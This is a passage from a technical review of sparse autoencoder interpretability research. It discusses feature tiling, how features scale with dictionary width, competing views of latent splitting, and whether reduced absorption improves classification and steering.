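where t is the feature's strength and ε the permitted error. The pressure disappears once k reaches d, because latents along the axes can then reconstruct every point. Since activations can't be negative, this takes two latents per dimension.

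*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of tiling. In shattering, almost no two latents fire on the same part of the manifold. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold.

Shattering is easy to mistake for an ordinary split. Suppose a narrow dictionary covers a circle with four latents, each firing on a quarter of it. A wider one uses 12, so each narrow latent has one child at the centre of its arc and one on either side. The last column below shows a dictionary of eight instead, where half the latents lie midway between two narrow ones:

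| Measure against a narrow latent | Central child of 12 | Outer child of 12 | Midway latent of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Activation cosine | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| P(narrow fires \| wide fires) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(wide fires \| narrow fires) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With 12 latents, the results on every measure look like a clean split into three. With eight, each midway latent matches two parents equally well. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the family tree's links join all the latents into a ring, which is a useful warning sign. Under dilution, siblings would overlap heavily and look more like duplicates.

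Training a second dictionary with a different seed offers another check for tiling. High decoder agreement and low activation agreement between the two dictionaries would suggest tiling, because the boundaries between tiles can fall anywhere, while the boundary between uppercase and lowercase stays in the same place. For example, if the second dictionary's 12 tiles are shifted by half a tile, each has a decoder cosine of 0.97 with its nearest match in the first but shares only half its firings with that match.

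Tiling can also distort the absorption score. Suppose 12 latents each fire on a different month, all months are equally common, and every latent also adds a little of a shared "month" direction. Each extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, so all 12 should count as main latents. SAEBench allows at most ten, so the other two months would count as absorbed, and the absorption score would be 17% even though no general month latent exists.

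### Does tiling use up the extra width?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath model how an ideal dictionary divides its latents among features. Feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, extra latents on one feature soon stop helping, and the number of features the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its width N. If β is smaller, tiling common features keeps paying off, and the number grows only as

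N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features. In a simulation with one very common continuous feature, 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues got the value of 0.05 from autoencoders trained on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point had the same strength. When strength varied, as it does in real activations, extra latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. They consider this probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling, but leave open which case applies to language models.

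Their estimate of α looks too unreliable to settle the question. They derive values of about 0.5 to 0.7 from firing rates in Gemma Scope, which fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 when sorted by frequency. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative.

The subspace-aware paper's experiment on artificial data matches the figure of two latents per dimension, but only when enough latents can fire. For features with 16 dimensions, about 32 TopK latents supplied 90% of the reconstruction at an L0 of 64. At an L0 of 32, the number rose to 647. Features with four dimensions used about eight latents at both settings. An L0 that is too low can therefore cause tiling as well as absorption, and it affects features with many dimensions first.

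### Is splitting a defect?

Researchers hold at least three views of splitting, which lead to different expectations:

| View | What it predicts | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A change of resolution | The children together cover the parent's inputs, and each has a clear meaning | Summed activations of the children against the parent's; recall of all the children on labelled text |
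| A sign that no width gives the right units | Wider dictionaries keep adding new latents and combining old ones, and the best width depends on the task | Stitching and meta-SAEs at several widths; task results by width |
| A failure of training | A better design keeps the same general latents at every width | Main latents per concept, absorption and agreement across seeds, at each width |

Chanin and colleagues take the first view of their two latents for L, because either the pair or a single latent may be more useful, depending on the purpose. They object instead to absorption. Labelled text can distinguish the two problems. When a latent has split by case, adding the uppercase and lowercase latents together restores recall, but an absorbed word stays missing until someone finds the latent that absorbed it.

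Leask and colleagues draw the second conclusion. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones. They used stitching to show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and meta-SAEs to show that many latents in wide dictionaries are not atomic.

Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. The concept-removal results in section 8 fit this advice, since the better of two widths depended on how many latents Chanin removed. But Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their evidence concerns the dictionaries that current training produces, so it doesn't rule out the third view.

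The best support for that view comes from Matryoshka dictionaries, which had one main latent per letter, while BatchTopK dictionaries had three. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) goes further by building the hierarchy into the network. It draws on earlier work suggesting that a category such as "dog" has its own direction and a small subspace in which each breed is a point. A top-level autoencoder detects general concepts, and each concept can switch on a smaller autoencoder for the details.

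The paper that introduced the label-free hierarchy measures also tested this design on image models. Parents and children fired together consistently, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning, and soft absorption remained. An imposed hierarchy can therefore pass a test of firing patterns without matching any real hierarchy.

The answer probably depends on the kind of feature. The two latents for L fit the first view well, but tiles on the ring of months don't, because a single latent has only one direction, whatever the autoencoder's width. Groups of latents may suit such features better, although the proof that an L1 penalty favours extra directions doesn't extend to TopK training.

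### Does less absorption make a dictionary more useful?

Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to make latents less useful for classification and for explaining how a model computes an answer. A latent with hidden exceptions is a poor classifier for something like deception, and an explanation may need many more latents if specific ones take over part of a general latent's role. The "short" example supports both points for a single word. A direct test would compare dictionaries with the same width and L0 but different absorption scores, and check whether those with lower scores perform better on tasks outside the benchmark.

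The subspace-aware paper comes closest to this for classification. For each family, the researchers chose up to six latents, or one group of six, that best detected the family. They then trained a linear classifier on those latents' activations to predict which member was present. The subspace-aware dictionaries had the least family absorption and the best accuracy, at 86.2%. Among the ordinary designs, though, BatchTopK was the most accurate, at 68.9%, but also had the highest mean family absorption.

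A latent that fires only on "Monday" identifies the day, which a faithful latent for all weekdays cannot do. Absorption can therefore make a dictionary worse at detecting a family, such as weekdays, while leaving it good at telling the members apart. Four designs are too few to establish a relation in either direction.

The evidence on steering is less direct. Adding a vector from the month group in Mistral-7B raised the probability that the next word was a month from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors of the same length raised it only to 5.9%. This shows that the group affects the output, but the experiment doesn't relate steering to absorption scores. In the letter-swapping experiment from section 6, edits worked better in narrower dictionaries, which also had less absorption, but width could have affected the edits in other ways.

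The subspace-aware dictionaries had lower absorption, but they preserved the model's predictions slightly less well (98.7% against 99.6% to 99.7%), and automatically generated descriptions of their groups were less accurate (83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%). Someone exploring what a model represents may care more about clear descriptions, while someone steering a known concept needs its parent and child latents to fire consistently. For circuit analysis, the most relevant test would be to count the latents needed to reproduce a behaviour, using dictionaries that differ in absorption but match in width and L0.
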